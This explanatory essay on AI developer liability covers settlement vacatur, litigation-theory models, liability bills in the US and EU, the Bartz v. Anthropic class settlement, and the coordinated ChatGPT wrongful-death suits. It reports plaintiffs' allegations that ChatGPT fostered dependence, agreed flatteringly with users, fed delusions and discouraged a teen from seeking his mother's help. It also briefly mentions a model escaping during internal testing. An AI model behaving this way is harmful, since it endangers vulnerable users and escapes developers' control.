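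Federal appeals courts used to routinely erase a judgment when the losing party settled during its appeal. Public Justice's *US Bancorp. Mortgage Company v. Bonner Mall Partnership*, a case page from an advocacy group that took part, describes the old practice as letting wealthy repeat litigants buy and destroy judicial decisions. The Supreme Court unanimously ended the practice in *U.S. Bancorp Mortgage Co. v. Bonner Mall Partnership* (1994), a dispute between a bank and the bankrupt owner of an Idaho shopping mall. The Court reasoned that a loser who settles has chosen to give up its appeal and so has no good claim to be rid of the judgment, and it added that precedents "are not merely the property of private litigants".

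The bank had argued that vacatur, the erasing of a judgment, encourages settlement. The Court replied that vacatur might discourage earlier settlements, because a company that knows it can erase a defeat has less to fear from a trial. The Court could not tell which effect was larger.

But the Court made an exception for "exceptional circumstances", and companies have used it. McDermott's *Eleventh Circuit Permits Lower Court Judgment to Be Vacated After Settlement* reports that a federal appeals court found such circumstances in 2016, when two insurers had made their settlement conditional on vacatur. Trial judges sometimes agree to vacate decisions as well. Coverage Opinions, an insurance law newsletter, describes an insurer that got a judge to vacate and seal an adverse decision as a condition of settling. A policyholders' group asked the court to reinstate the decision and failed in January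 2018, though the decision was still available online.

Whether later plaintiffs can rely on an earlier finding of fault will matter most to AI developers after the first large verdict over a chatbot death. The ruling in Garcia was not a final judgment and contained no finding of fault that a later family could have relied on.

### Does litigation weed out bad rules?

Some economists expected litigation to improve the law even if judges had no interest in improving it. Paul Rubin and George Priest each published a version of this theory in 1977. Rubin's version, as he explains in *Judge Made Law* (1998), starts from the fact that only litigated cases can change the law. A wasteful rule costs one side more than it benefits the other, which makes the two sides less likely to settle. Judges therefore see wasteful rules more often and have more chances to overturn them.

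The safeguard from the first section costs the developer $10 million and prevents $50 million of harm. Suppose that courts do not hold developers liable for leaving it out, that one insurer bears all the harm, and that a trial has a 30 per cent chance of changing the rule. A trial is then worth 0.3 × $50 million = $15 million to the insurer in future savings, and it costs the developer 0.3 × $10 million = $3 million. If the two agree about the present claim, they will go to trial whenever their combined gain from future cases exceeds their combined trial costs. Here the gain is $12 million and the trial costs are $2 million, so they go to trial. If the claimant were instead a family that will never sue again, it would gain nothing from future cases, and the two sides would settle.

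| Current rule | Plaintiff | What a trial is worth in future cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer not liable | Insurer | Insurer +$15 million, developer −$3 million | Trial |
| Developer liable | Insurer | Insurer −$15 million, developer +$3 million | Settlement |
| Developer not liable | Family | Family $0, developer −$3 million | Settlement |
| Developer liable | Family | Family $0, developer +$3 million | Trial |

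With an insurer, only the wasteful rule goes to court, while with a family, only the better one does. Future victims still lose the $50 million, but they are not parties to the family's case.

Rubin (1982) distinguishes three situations in *Common Law and Statute Law*. If both sides have a lasting interest, the law should tend towards efficient rules. If neither does, nobody has a reason to push for change. If only one does, precedent comes to favour that side, whether or not its preferred rule is good.

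Priest's version does not need anyone to think ahead. Harmful rules cause bigger losses, which lead to more lawsuits and so to more scrutiny of those rules. This seems too optimistic about AI injuries. A rule that favours developers also makes each claim less likely to succeed, so lawyers on contingency fees turn claims away. A bad enough rule could therefore survive because too few cases reach court to challenge it. William Landes and Richard Posner also objected in 1979 that challenging a precedent can strengthen it.

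The history of American tort law is the strongest evidence against the idea that the rules drift steadily in companies' favour. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), mid-century scholars and judges set out to make manufacturers pay for the harm their products did. The American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, wrote strict liability for products into its guidance in 1964, and most states adopted it within a few years. The law moved a long way in favour of injured consumers, even though they were one-shotters, people who rarely go to court.

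One explanation is that the plaintiffs' lawyers were repeat litigants. Rubin and Martin Bailey argued in 1994, according to Rubin's survey, that plaintiffs' attorneys shaped modern tort law. The firms now repeatedly suing OpenAI have a similar interest in future cases. They are imperfect stand-ins for future victims, since the client decides whether to settle and a contingency-fee lawyer may welcome the money. But their involvement makes the theory that only defendants have a lasting stake in the rules too pessimistic for wrongful death claims. The theory fits better where damages are too small to attract lawyers, because then nobody on the victims' side has such a stake.

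### How gun makers got a statute

Manufacturers regained protection from lawsuits mainly through legislation rather than court rulings. After an insurance crisis in the 1980s, many states capped damages and tightened the standards for evidence. Congress gave gun makers much stronger protection.

In 1998, New Orleans and Chicago sued the gun industry over the cost of gun violence, and within a few years more than thirty cities and counties had done the same. The plaintiffs argued that manufacturers sold to dealers they should have known were supplying criminals. Many of these suits failed, but defending them was expensive, and one large verdict could have bankrupted a manufacturer. In 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, by 65 to 31 in the Senate and 283 to 144 in the House. It bars most civil suits against gun makers and dealers over crimes committed with their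 products, and it required courts to dismiss pending suits of this kind. In return, the industry accepted little more than a requirement to supply a lock or other storage device with handguns.

One exception to the act covers negligent entrustment, the theory that a victim's family has used against OpenAI, and another covers companies that knowingly break laws on selling or marketing guns. Families of victims of the Sandy Hook school shooting used the marketing exception against Remington, whose insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. But in 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's suit against American gun makers because the complaint did not plausibly show that they had helped dealers break the law.

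The gun industry's situation resembles that of AI developers in one respect, since the plaintiffs in the Florida shooting suits also want a company to pay for a customer's crime. The political comparison is weaker. The gun industry was small, but it had the support of millions of gun owners and a powerful membership organisation. AI developers have far more money but no obvious equivalent of the hunters who fear that lawsuits will make rifles unaffordable. They also disagree with each other. OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state regulation and started in 2025 with more than $100 million. In early 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

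### Bills to limit AI liability

Legislators have proposed both shields and new ways to sue. These are the main American measures that deal with liability.

| Measure | Sponsor | Direction | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (S. 2081) | Cynthia Lummis, Republican | Limits | Introduced June 2025 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Bill Cunningham, Democrat | Limits | In committee in April 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) | Dick Durbin, Democrat, and Josh Hawley, Republican | Expands | Introduced September 2025 |
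| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Expands | Still a draft in December 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | Scott Wiener, Democrat | Expands | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California AB 316 | Maggy Krell, Democrat | Expands | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 243 | Steve Padilla, Democrat | Expands | In force since January 2026 |

Congress had enacted neither of the two numbered federal bills by August 2026, and both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless they pass first. In August 2026, Axios described the Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images, as the main federal AI law so far.

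The broadest attempted limit was federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI regulation, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. The House text made an exception for general laws that treat AI like comparable technology, so it would probably have blocked state liability statutes written specifically for AI but not ordinary negligence suits. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and officials to draft a pre-emption bill, but an executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law.

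The RISE Act is much narrower. It would protect a developer when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its system to serve a client and the system makes a mistake. The developer would have to publish technical documentation and would lose the protection if it had been reckless. The bill would not affect Garcia's case, but it could affect a case like the epilepsy suit if a doctor, rather than the patient, had asked ChatGPT for the tapering schedule.

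Under Dean Ball's proposal, the government would license several private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers every year. A developer that chose to join and passed its audits would be immune from tort suits over harm caused by other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. To discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body, the government could revoke that body's licence, and every developer it had certified would lose its immunity.

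That penalty might be too severe to use, because a commission that has to expose five careful companies in order to punish a sixth will be tempted to wait.

Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. Nobody can sue the phone company over a swindler's calls, and Ball thinks that a company selling something as general as intelligence cannot be responsible for everything people do with it. The comparison fits some suits better than others, because a chatbot, unlike a telephone, can write the swindler's script or tell him that his victim deserves it. The safe harbour would probably end the claims over the Florida shooting. It would leave claims like Garcia's, that the app's own design harmed its user, and it expressly keeps liability for a model that escapes during internal testing, which is close to what happened in the Hugging Face break-in. The suits over Suzanne Adams would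 be a hard case, since her son killed her but the plaintiffs blame ChatGPT for his delusions.

California's SB 813, a 2025 bill by Senator Jerry McNerney, drew on the same idea and stalled.

### Illinois SB 3444

The Illinois bill that OpenAI backed requires less of developers in return for protection from liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) summarises it as protecting a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" if the developer did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and has published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also comply by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Critical harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in property damage, and the protection applies to models that cost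 more than $100 million in computing to train (Quartz, 2026).

This produces an odd result. A developer whose carelessness seriously injures 99 people can face negligence suits from all of them, but if it injures 100 and has published its documents, it owes nothing unless the victims can prove recklessness or intent. Ball suggests that legislators could do the reverse and protect developers only when damage is below a threshold, such as $500 million.

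An OpenAI spokesperson told Wired, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), that the company supports the approach because it reduces the risk of serious harm while still letting people have the technology. PPC Land called this a notable shift for a company that had mostly fought restrictive bills. Gabriel Weil told Fortune that the approach was "pretty indefensible" because it would give developers near-total protection in exchange for a very weak requirement.

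Weil seems right about the exchange. A 2025 California law, SB 53, already requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, so meeting the Illinois condition would take them little extra work. The protection is nearly total, but a developer that knew about a serious danger and ignored it could still be reckless and lose it. The bill would not affect the suits OpenAI now faces over individual deaths.

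### Bills to expand AI liability

People suing the developers have also helped their critics. In September 2025, Garcia and Matthew Raine told a Senate subcommittee about their sons. Hawley chaired the hearing, and later that month he and Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act. The bill would define AI systems as products, which would settle by statute whether ChatGPT is one. It would also create a federal claim for defective design and missing warnings, and stop developers from using their terms of service to disclaim liability.

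One-shotters can influence rules without winning a judgment. *The Upside of Losing*, an essay by the law professor Ben Depoorter, argues that even a defeat can help a cause, because it shows the public what the current law does to people. This strategy is risky for plaintiffs, who have to live with the defeat. But the argument suggests that a developer that defeats a sympathetic family on a technicality may later face less favorable legislation.

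California has gone further than Congress. AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI acted autonomously, though they can still dispute causation, foreseeability and the victim's share of the blame. SB 243, by contrast, creates a new claim. It requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets anyone injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation plus legal fees. The fees may matter more than the damages, because they let lawyers take cases in which a one-third share of the damages would not cover the work. Garcia publicly supported that bill too.

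SB 1047, a more ambitious bill, would have required frontier developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after heavy lobbying from much of the industry.

The draft SAFE AI Act takes up some of the same issues at the federal level. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That could help a company whose systems an agent breaks into, because the company would have no contract with the developer and might struggle to show which precaution the developer failed to take. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

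### What the developers have asked for

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in a 2024 letter, arguing that the federal government should set the rules for frontier AI. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, it proposed that companies cooperate voluntarily with federal testing and get relief from the hundreds of AI bills in state legislatures.

Google also asked for federal pre-emption in its submission that month. It argued that customers should carry more of the responsibility for how they use a model, because the developer often cannot see or control that use. This argument is reasonable when a hospital misuses a model it has bought, but weak for the Gemini app, because Google is both developer and operator. In its letter against SB 1047, Meta objected to holding developers responsible for what others do with openly released models.

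Anthropic came closest to asking for liability. In its July 2024 letter on SB 1047, it asked the state to drop pre-harm enforcement and instead hold developers responsible for catastrophes they actually caused. After the bill was amended, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Liability appealed to Anthropic partly as a replacement for detailed regulation, so the July letter doesn't show that the company would welcome both.

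### Europe

The European Union has also dropped one liability law and kept another. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. Industry groups opposed it, member states were unenthusiastic, and the Commission withdrew it in 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement.

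The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. A victim must show a defect, an injury and a causal link, but does not have to prove carelessness. Courts can order disclosure, and can presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It excludes open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Hyperdimensional says that Europe's software liability rules do not apply to AI at all, which seems to confuse this directive with another that was withdrawn.

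Statutes will give European victims much of what American plaintiffs are still asking judges for. But European victims will probably bring fewer large cases, because punitive damages and contingency fees are much less common in Europe.

### How much developers have won

AI developers lack the legal protection that gun makers have. Congress has not given developers general immunity, and California liability laws now in force make suing them easier. Their clearest legislative victories, such as the veto of SB 1047, blocked new duties but left existing tort law unchanged.

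Unsettled tort law helps developers more than it may appear to, because every plaintiff's lawyer has to account for the chance that a case might lose on the open product and free speech questions. Each settlement leaves those questions open longer. But Hyperdimensional calls relying on the status quo the riskiest course for the industry, because one adverse line of decisions could allow so many suits that only a statute could stop them. Legislators could undo a ruling that ChatGPT is a product but not a Supreme Court ruling that the First Amendment protects what it writes, so the free speech cases are where developers could win lasting protection.

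The lawsuits against AI developers are also still recent. Garcia filed her complaint in October 2024, while the act that ended the city suits against gun makers came seven years after the first of them. A liability shield passed in 2027 or later could still cover pending suits, as the gun law did.

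## How small claimants combine

Most of a developer's advantages in court come from having many similar cases, and people with the same complaint can gain some of those advantages by suing together. In 1974, Galanter proposed organising one-shotters (people who rarely go to court) into groups that could plan for the long run and afford good lawyers. American claimants can share a specialist law firm, join a class action (one lawsuit on behalf of many people with similar claims), or have one judge manage their separate suits.

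### Splitting the cost

In the earlier example of a $400,000 claim over dangerous medication advice, a contingency-fee lawyer would have spent $150,000 to earn an expected fee of about $67,000. But much of that work concerns the company and would be the same for any patient. Suppose that $120,000 goes on finding out how the developer built and tested its model, and $30,000 on the patient's own medical history. A lawyer with n such clients does the first part only once, so each client costs

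$30,000 + $120,000 ÷ n.

With three clients that is $70,000 each, which is still too much. With four it is $60,000, and the lawyer can take them all.

A lawyer can also justify spending more on evidence for a group. Suppose an expert study of the model costs $1 million and would raise the chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent. The study would add about $13,000 to the lawyer's expected fee with one client, but $1.3 million with 100. With 100 clients, the lawyer therefore pays for the study, and every client gets a stronger case than any could have afforded alone. A developer facing 100 suits can justify spending more on its own experts for the same reason.

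Very small claims need a much bigger group. If a claim is worth $3,000, has an even chance of success and pays the lawyer a third, the expected fee is $500. This is what happens when the whole case costs $30 million to bring:

| Number of $3,000 claims | Expected fee | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | No lawyer takes it |
| 10,000 | $5 million | No lawyer takes it |
| 60,000 | $30 million | Breaks even |
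| 480,000 | $240 million | Easily worth bringing |

The case in the last row is close in size to the authors' case against Anthropic, although judges rarely let lawyers keep a third of such a large recovery.

### Firms that sue the same companies repeatedly

A family suing OpenAI for the first time may have a lawyer who has already sued the company many times. Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center, a Seattle firm founded in 2021, brought Garcia's case in October 2024. Thirteen months later, according to their petition to group the ChatGPT cases, they had six cases pending against Character Technologies and seven against OpenAI, and were investigating dozens of other possible claims. The petition led to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). It also describes the Raines' complaint, which Tech Justice Law helped to write, as building largely on the Character.AI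 case.

These firms therefore have the low start-up costs that Galanter attributed to repeat players. They have already hired AI experts whose work should be useful in several cases. They presumably also know what Google and Character Technologies paid to settle.

A firm that works for contingency fees has to cover years of expenses before it earns anything. Some firms borrow, and others turn to litigation funders, investors who pay for a case in return for part of any recovery and lose their money if the case fails. The consultancy Westfleet Advisors estimated that American commercial funders had about $16 billion in assets in 2024. Much of that money backs businesses suing other businesses, and it is unclear how much would be available to bereaved families.

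Outside funding can make an ordinary plaintiff a serious threat to a company. The investor Peter Thiel secretly spent about $10 million on suits against the news site Gawker, including one by the wrestler Hulk Hogan over a sex tape. In 2016 a jury awarded Hogan $140 million, and Gawker went bankrupt. But Thiel had his own grudge against Gawker, which had reported years earlier that he was gay. A funder's aims can differ from the client's in more ordinary cases too. If a law firm owes a funder $3 million out of its one-third fee, it earns nothing unless the case settles for more than $9 million, so it may want to refuse a lower offer that its clients would gladly take.

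### Bartz v. Anthropic

The authors Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in federal court in San Francisco in August 2024 for copying their books without permission. Anthropic relied on fair use, a defence that allows some unlicensed copying of copyrighted work.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a language model on books was fair use, because the purpose was to produce new writing and the authors did not allege that the model gave users copies of their books. He also ruled that Anthropic could buy printed books and scan them. But it had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate sites and kept them as a permanent library. Alsup held that fair use did not excuse this and ordered a trial over the pirated copies.

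At that point three authors were suing Anthropic. In July 2025 Alsup certified a class, which let them sue for everyone in the same position. A federal court certifies a class seeking damages only if the questions its members share outweigh those that differ between them, and if one lawsuit is the best way to decide the claims. The piracy claims fit these requirements well because Anthropic had downloaded two whole collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, which made the main facts the same for every book in them.

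Alsup kept the class manageable by limiting it to books with a standard identifying number and a timely copyright registration. That excluded many authors. Removing duplicates shortened the list further, to 482,460 works.

Registration also allowed the owners to seek statutory damages, which are sums set by law that a copyright owner can claim without proving financial loss. The notice to class members gave the possible range as $200 to $150,000 per work.

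| Amount per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|
| $200 (minimum for innocent infringement) | $96 million |
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $362 million |
| About $3,100 (the settlement) | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 (ordinary maximum) | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 (maximum for wilful infringement) | $72 billion |

If the suit had covered only ten books, the most Anthropic could have lost would have been $1.5 million. Class certification raised the maximum to more than it could have paid in 2025. Even a one in ten chance of a $30,000 award per work would have had an expected cost of $1.45 billion, nearly the amount of the settlement.

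Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit for permission to appeal the class certification, a request the court could refuse. Trial was due that December, but the two sides agreed on settlement terms in August, before the Ninth Circuit had answered.

Some judges think class actions put unfair pressure on defendants to settle. In 1995 Judge Richard Posner broke up a class of people with haemophilia who had caught HIV from blood products. The manufacturers had won 12 of the first 13 individual trials. Posner estimated that the 300 separate suits might cost them about $125 million, while a single trial for a class of thousands could cost $25 billion, so they might have to settle even if they were probably not liable.

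The objection has less force against Anthropic, which had already lost the argument that fair use covered its pirated library. The pressure came partly from statutory damages, whose top rate has little to do with what any author lost, and partly from victims who would otherwise never have sued. By April 2026, owners had claimed 91.3 per cent of the works on the list, whereas only about 1.5 per cent of patients injured by negligence in the New York hospital study made a claim. In the formula for expected liability, a class action can bring the share of victims who sue close to 1, at least for people in the class.

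### The settlement and the lawyers' fee

Alsup gave preliminary approval in September 2025 and later retired. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, gave final approval in July 2026 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). After the lawyers' fee and other costs, about $2,855 is left for each work, which authors often have to share with a publisher.

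The deal requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, except where it has a legal duty to preserve evidence. In the deal, Anthropic also states that it trained none of its commercially released models on either collection. In return, the owners give up claims over Anthropic's copying and training up to 25 August 2025. They keep any claims about later conduct or about what Claude writes.

Owners of 1,802 works opted out, which left them free to sue on their own. There were also 54 objections to the deal or comments on it. Many objectors wanted more money, and some asked the judge to make Anthropic delete its models or stop training on scanned books. Martínez-Olguín replied that such orders went beyond what the case could achieve, and that the class would have received nothing if it had lost at trial. She added that even winning was risky, because courts have questioned whether very large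 totals of statutory damages are constitutional. Objectors then had 30 days to appeal, and such an appeal can delay payment to everyone.

The authors' lawyers, from Lieff Cabraser Heimann & Bernstein and Susman Godfrey, first asked for $300 million and then for $187.5 million. The judge gave them $101.6 million. Their time, including work still to be done, was worth $27.1 million at their normal rates, and she multiplied that by 3.75 to reward them for the risk and the result. The $187.5 million request would have required a multiplier of 6.92, which she considered a windfall.

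Their time and $2.6 million of expenses come to about $62 for each work. No author could have brought such a case alone for anywhere near that little.

Cutting the fee from $187.5 million added about $178 per work to the owners' payout, but it could make lawyers less willing to take risky cases for future claimants. A firm that gets 3.75 times its normal rates when it wins, and nothing when it loses, breaks even on cases with a 27 per cent chance of success. At 6.92 times, it breaks even at 14 per cent. The reduced fee still seems large enough to attract lawyers to the next case of this kind, and both firms already represent copyright owners against other AI companies.

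### What the Anthropic deal settled

The lawsuit was the first to settle in a wave of copyright cases over AI training data, according to Daily Journal's *Anthropic settlement wins final approval; judge reduces lawyers' fee request by $86M* (2026). It gave other authors a settlement amount to refer to but little legal precedent. No appeals court reviewed the fair use ruling or the class certification, so neither binds another judge. Two days after Alsup's fair use ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided a similar case in Meta's favour, but wrote that training on copyrighted books would often be unlawful because the models' output could flood the market for those books.

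The question was still open late in 2026. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that a federal judge in Manhattan would soon consider it in combined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft. The plaintiffs include The New York Times and the Authors Guild, and the judge had accepted 56 briefs from outsiders.

The $3,000 price applies to pirating books, not to training on them. A developer that buys its books can cite Alsup's ruling and offer authors nothing, while one that downloaded them illegally now has to argue about that figure. Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* reports that two publishers and a group of authors have since made similar piracy claims against the companies behind the Grok chatbot.

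Courts do not always let authors who prefer to sue for themselves combine their claims as they want. Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split* describes a group of writers, including the journalist John Carreyrou, who sued Anthropic, Apple, Google and three other companies together. A judge told them to bring a separate case against each company. Many claimants can usually join in a suit against one developer if it treated them all alike, but suing several developers in one case is harder.

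### Why bereaved families don't get a class action

Personal injury claims rarely qualify for class treatment, because the differences between victims matter too much. The leading case is *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), where the Supreme Court rejected a class settlement for people exposed to asbestos. The class members had been exposed to different products for different lengths of time. Some had cancer, some had no symptoms yet, and some had smoked.

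The ChatGPT cases have the same problem. A jury could decide once, for everybody, whether OpenAI tested a model properly, but it would have to decide separately whether the model caused the death of a 16-year-old in California and whether it caused the delusions of a 48-year-old man. The law sets a fixed sum for a pirated book but not for a death, so a jury also has to value each family's loss individually.

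Legislators can make small claims easier to combine by attaching a fixed sum to each one. California's SB 243, which sets a minimum of $1,000 per violation, might support a class action over companion chatbots. But only people injured by a violation can sue under it, and proving injury could again depend on each person's circumstances. Claims about data collection are better suited to class actions, since a company tends to collect data from everyone in the same way. Bernard and Hendrix report that in October 2026, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action over OpenAI's collection of children's data.

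Class waivers in a company's terms of service also make it harder for users to combine their claims. The authors who sued Anthropic did not face this obstacle because their claims were about books the company took from pirate sites, not about their use of Claude.

### Coordinated proceedings and the lawyers who lead them

Families who cannot form a class can still have one judge handle their cases together. In a coordinated proceeding, each family keeps its own lawsuit and lawyer, and can refuse a settlement that others accept. The judge supervises discovery and decides the legal questions the cases share. The parties then usually try a few cases, called bellwethers, to learn what the others are worth. The federal version is called multidistrict litigation. California has its own version, which its courts have applied generously. In 1992 an appeals court there ruled in favour of coordinating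 about 600 breast implant suits, although they involved different manufacturers, designs and injuries.

A few lawyers have to do the shared work, so the judge commonly appoints lead lawyers for the plaintiffs. They are paid partly through a common-benefit fee, a percentage of every plaintiff's recovery. Without this fee, each lawyer would do best to wait for someone else to question the company's engineers.

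*Repeat Players in Multidistrict Litigation* (2017), by Elizabeth Burch and Margaret Williams, examines who these leaders are. They listed the lead lawyers in the 73 federal proceedings over defective products and misleading sales that were pending in May 2013, and mapped who had worked with whom. The same people appeared repeatedly on both sides. Five lawyers were at the centre of the network by every measure Burch and Williams used.

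Burch and Williams then read the private settlements they could find from these proceedings. Nearly all contained a term that helped the defendant end the litigation for good, and nearly all contained one that increased the lead lawyers' common-benefit fees. They were troubled to see lawyers bargain over their own fees with the opposing side. A contingency fee is supposed to rise only when the client gets more, but these lawyers could earn more by giving the defendant something it wanted.

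Under the 2007 settlement over the painkiller Vioxx, clients who wanted a trial could lose their lawyers. Merck, the drug's manufacturer, agreed to pay $4.85 billion but could withdraw if fewer than 85 per cent of eligible claimants joined. Participating lawyers had to recommend the deal to all of their clients and, where ethics rules allowed, stop representing anyone who refused it.

This evidence justifies suspicion but does not show that the clients lost money. No one knows what less experienced lawyers would have obtained from the same companies, and they might well have done worse. Merck had won most of the Vioxx trials before it settled, so the claimants' lawyers did not have an obviously strong bargaining position. Defendants will also pay more for a deal that ends nearly all the claims, and some of that money goes to the clients.

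Clients in a coordinated proceeding have less protection than the authors had. A judge must approve a class settlement and can cut the lawyers' fee, as Martínez-Olguín did. When separate suits settle privately, usually no judge has to decide whether the terms are fair, so families suing over ChatGPT will depend more on their lawyers' honesty than the authors did.

### The ChatGPT cases

The California proceeding, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, began with a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine. Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April. His parents allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant and discouraged him from telling his mother how he felt. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened.

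OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, it argued that he had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms, which require a parent's permission for users under 18. It also said that he had been thinking about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven more suits on 6 November 2025, one of them with the Lanier Law Firm. Relatives brought four of these over the deaths of Zane Shamblin (23), Amaurie Lacey (17), Joe Ceccanti (48) and Joshua Enneking. Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin brought the other three, alleging that ChatGPT made them delusional. Brooks says it convinced him that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery.

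All eight suits concern the same model, GPT-4o, and harm that happened in or after April 2025. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released it without reasonable testing and designed it to make people dependent. They blame features including its memory of intimate details, its human mannerisms and its tendency to agree with users. They claim strict product liability and negligence. The four families who sued in November over a death also allege that OpenAI broke California's law against encouraging suicide. Proving this would help them establish negligence.

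Eight days after filing, the two groups asked for coordination. They estimated that preparing all eight cases would require questioning at least 20 OpenAI staff, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. Questioning the same 20 staff separately for every plaintiff would take 160 depositions instead of 20.

OpenAI supported the request to coordinate the cases. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which is suing for the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her. In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court granted coordination for what had become 12 cases and paused them all until a judge was assigned. The Raines had sued ten weeks before the November group and may have seen little benefit in waiting for the others, since joining a group can delay the plaintiffs who sued first.

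Coordinating the cases before one judge also makes the overall result less predictable. Suppose every judge has an even chance of ruling that ChatGPT is a service, which would end the product liability claims. If 12 judges ruled separately, OpenAI would probably win this ruling in about half of the cases. With one judge, it wins in all of them or in none, unless a higher court disagrees. Each family faces the same odds either way, but a law firm that represents many families could lose a large part of its investment in a single ruling.

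### The federal case

OpenAI has not managed to bring every related claim before the same judge. In December 2025 the law firm Hagens Berman filed *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation* in federal court for the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The complaint alleges that GPT-4o reinforced his paranoia over hundreds of hours of use.

OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the federal case because state courts were already dealing with the same events. Federal judges can do that only in exceptional circumstances, and in April 2026 Seeborg refused. According to Daily Journal, he wrote that OpenAI's lawyers "repeatedly misstate the law" on when a federal court must give way. He also saw a difference between the two suits. The state case is about whether ChatGPT contributed to Adams's killing, and the federal one is about whether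 it contributed to her son's suicide. OpenAI might have known about one danger and not the other, which would affect whether it should have warned users.

A second court gives plaintiffs another chance at a favorable ruling. If the state judge rules that ChatGPT is a service, Seeborg could still treat it as a product. But the two estates may need to tell different stories. Adams's estate has to persuade a jury that OpenAI should pay for what Soelberg did, while Soelberg's estate has to present him as a victim.

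### Where the cases stood in December 2026

The California group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December 2026, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In one of the newest, the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, alleges that ChatGPT drew him into dark philosophical conversations and romanticised death. Two other plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say that months of conversations made them psychotic. Tech Justice Law (2026) is working on their cases with McKool Smith, a large trial firm better known for business disputes. The firm's involvement suggests that commercial lawyers now think these claims can be profitable.

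Ten months after coordination began, a central question was still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the families did not yet know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

Bellwether trials would give both sides their first public evidence of how much a jury would award for a death linked to a chatbot. The choice of cases will matter a great deal because the people involved differ so much in age and medical history. But OpenAI could settle whichever bellwether case looks most dangerous to it, as Snap and TikTok did before the social media trial.

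## Private verdicts beside state settlements

The social media litigation is about three years ahead of the ChatGPT cases. In 2026, an individual and a group of state governments each took Meta to trial over harm to young users, so we can compare what the two kinds of plaintiff got from the same company.

### The first private verdict

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to Kaley G.M., a 20-year-old who had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. Her suit, *K.G.M.*, was the first bellwether among thousands of cases before Judge Carolyn Kuhl. According to Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026), no jury had previously awarded damages over the design of a social media platform.

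Kaley's lawyers blamed autoplay, infinite scroll, notifications and algorithmic recommendations, which they said Meta and Google had built to keep children using the apps. They did not base the case on what other users had posted, because Section 230 would probably have blocked such a claim. Matthew Bergman, whose Social Media Victims Law Center is also suing OpenAI, led the development of this "product defect" theory. The jury found that the companies had designed the apps negligently.

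The companies argued that Kaley's troubles came from her childhood. They pointed to her father's departure when she was 3, abuse by her mother, and medical records that barely mentioned social media. Ten of the twelve jurors still found for her on negligence and harm. Only nine, the minimum for a civil verdict in California, agreed on the damages and how to divide them.

The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, 70 per cent of it from Meta and 30 per cent from Google. It also found malice and added $3 million in punitive damages, split the same way. Meta's total was $4.2 million and Google's was $1.8 million. The jurors had heard that Meta's shareholders' equity was about $217 billion, and $4.2 million is about 0.002 per cent of that.

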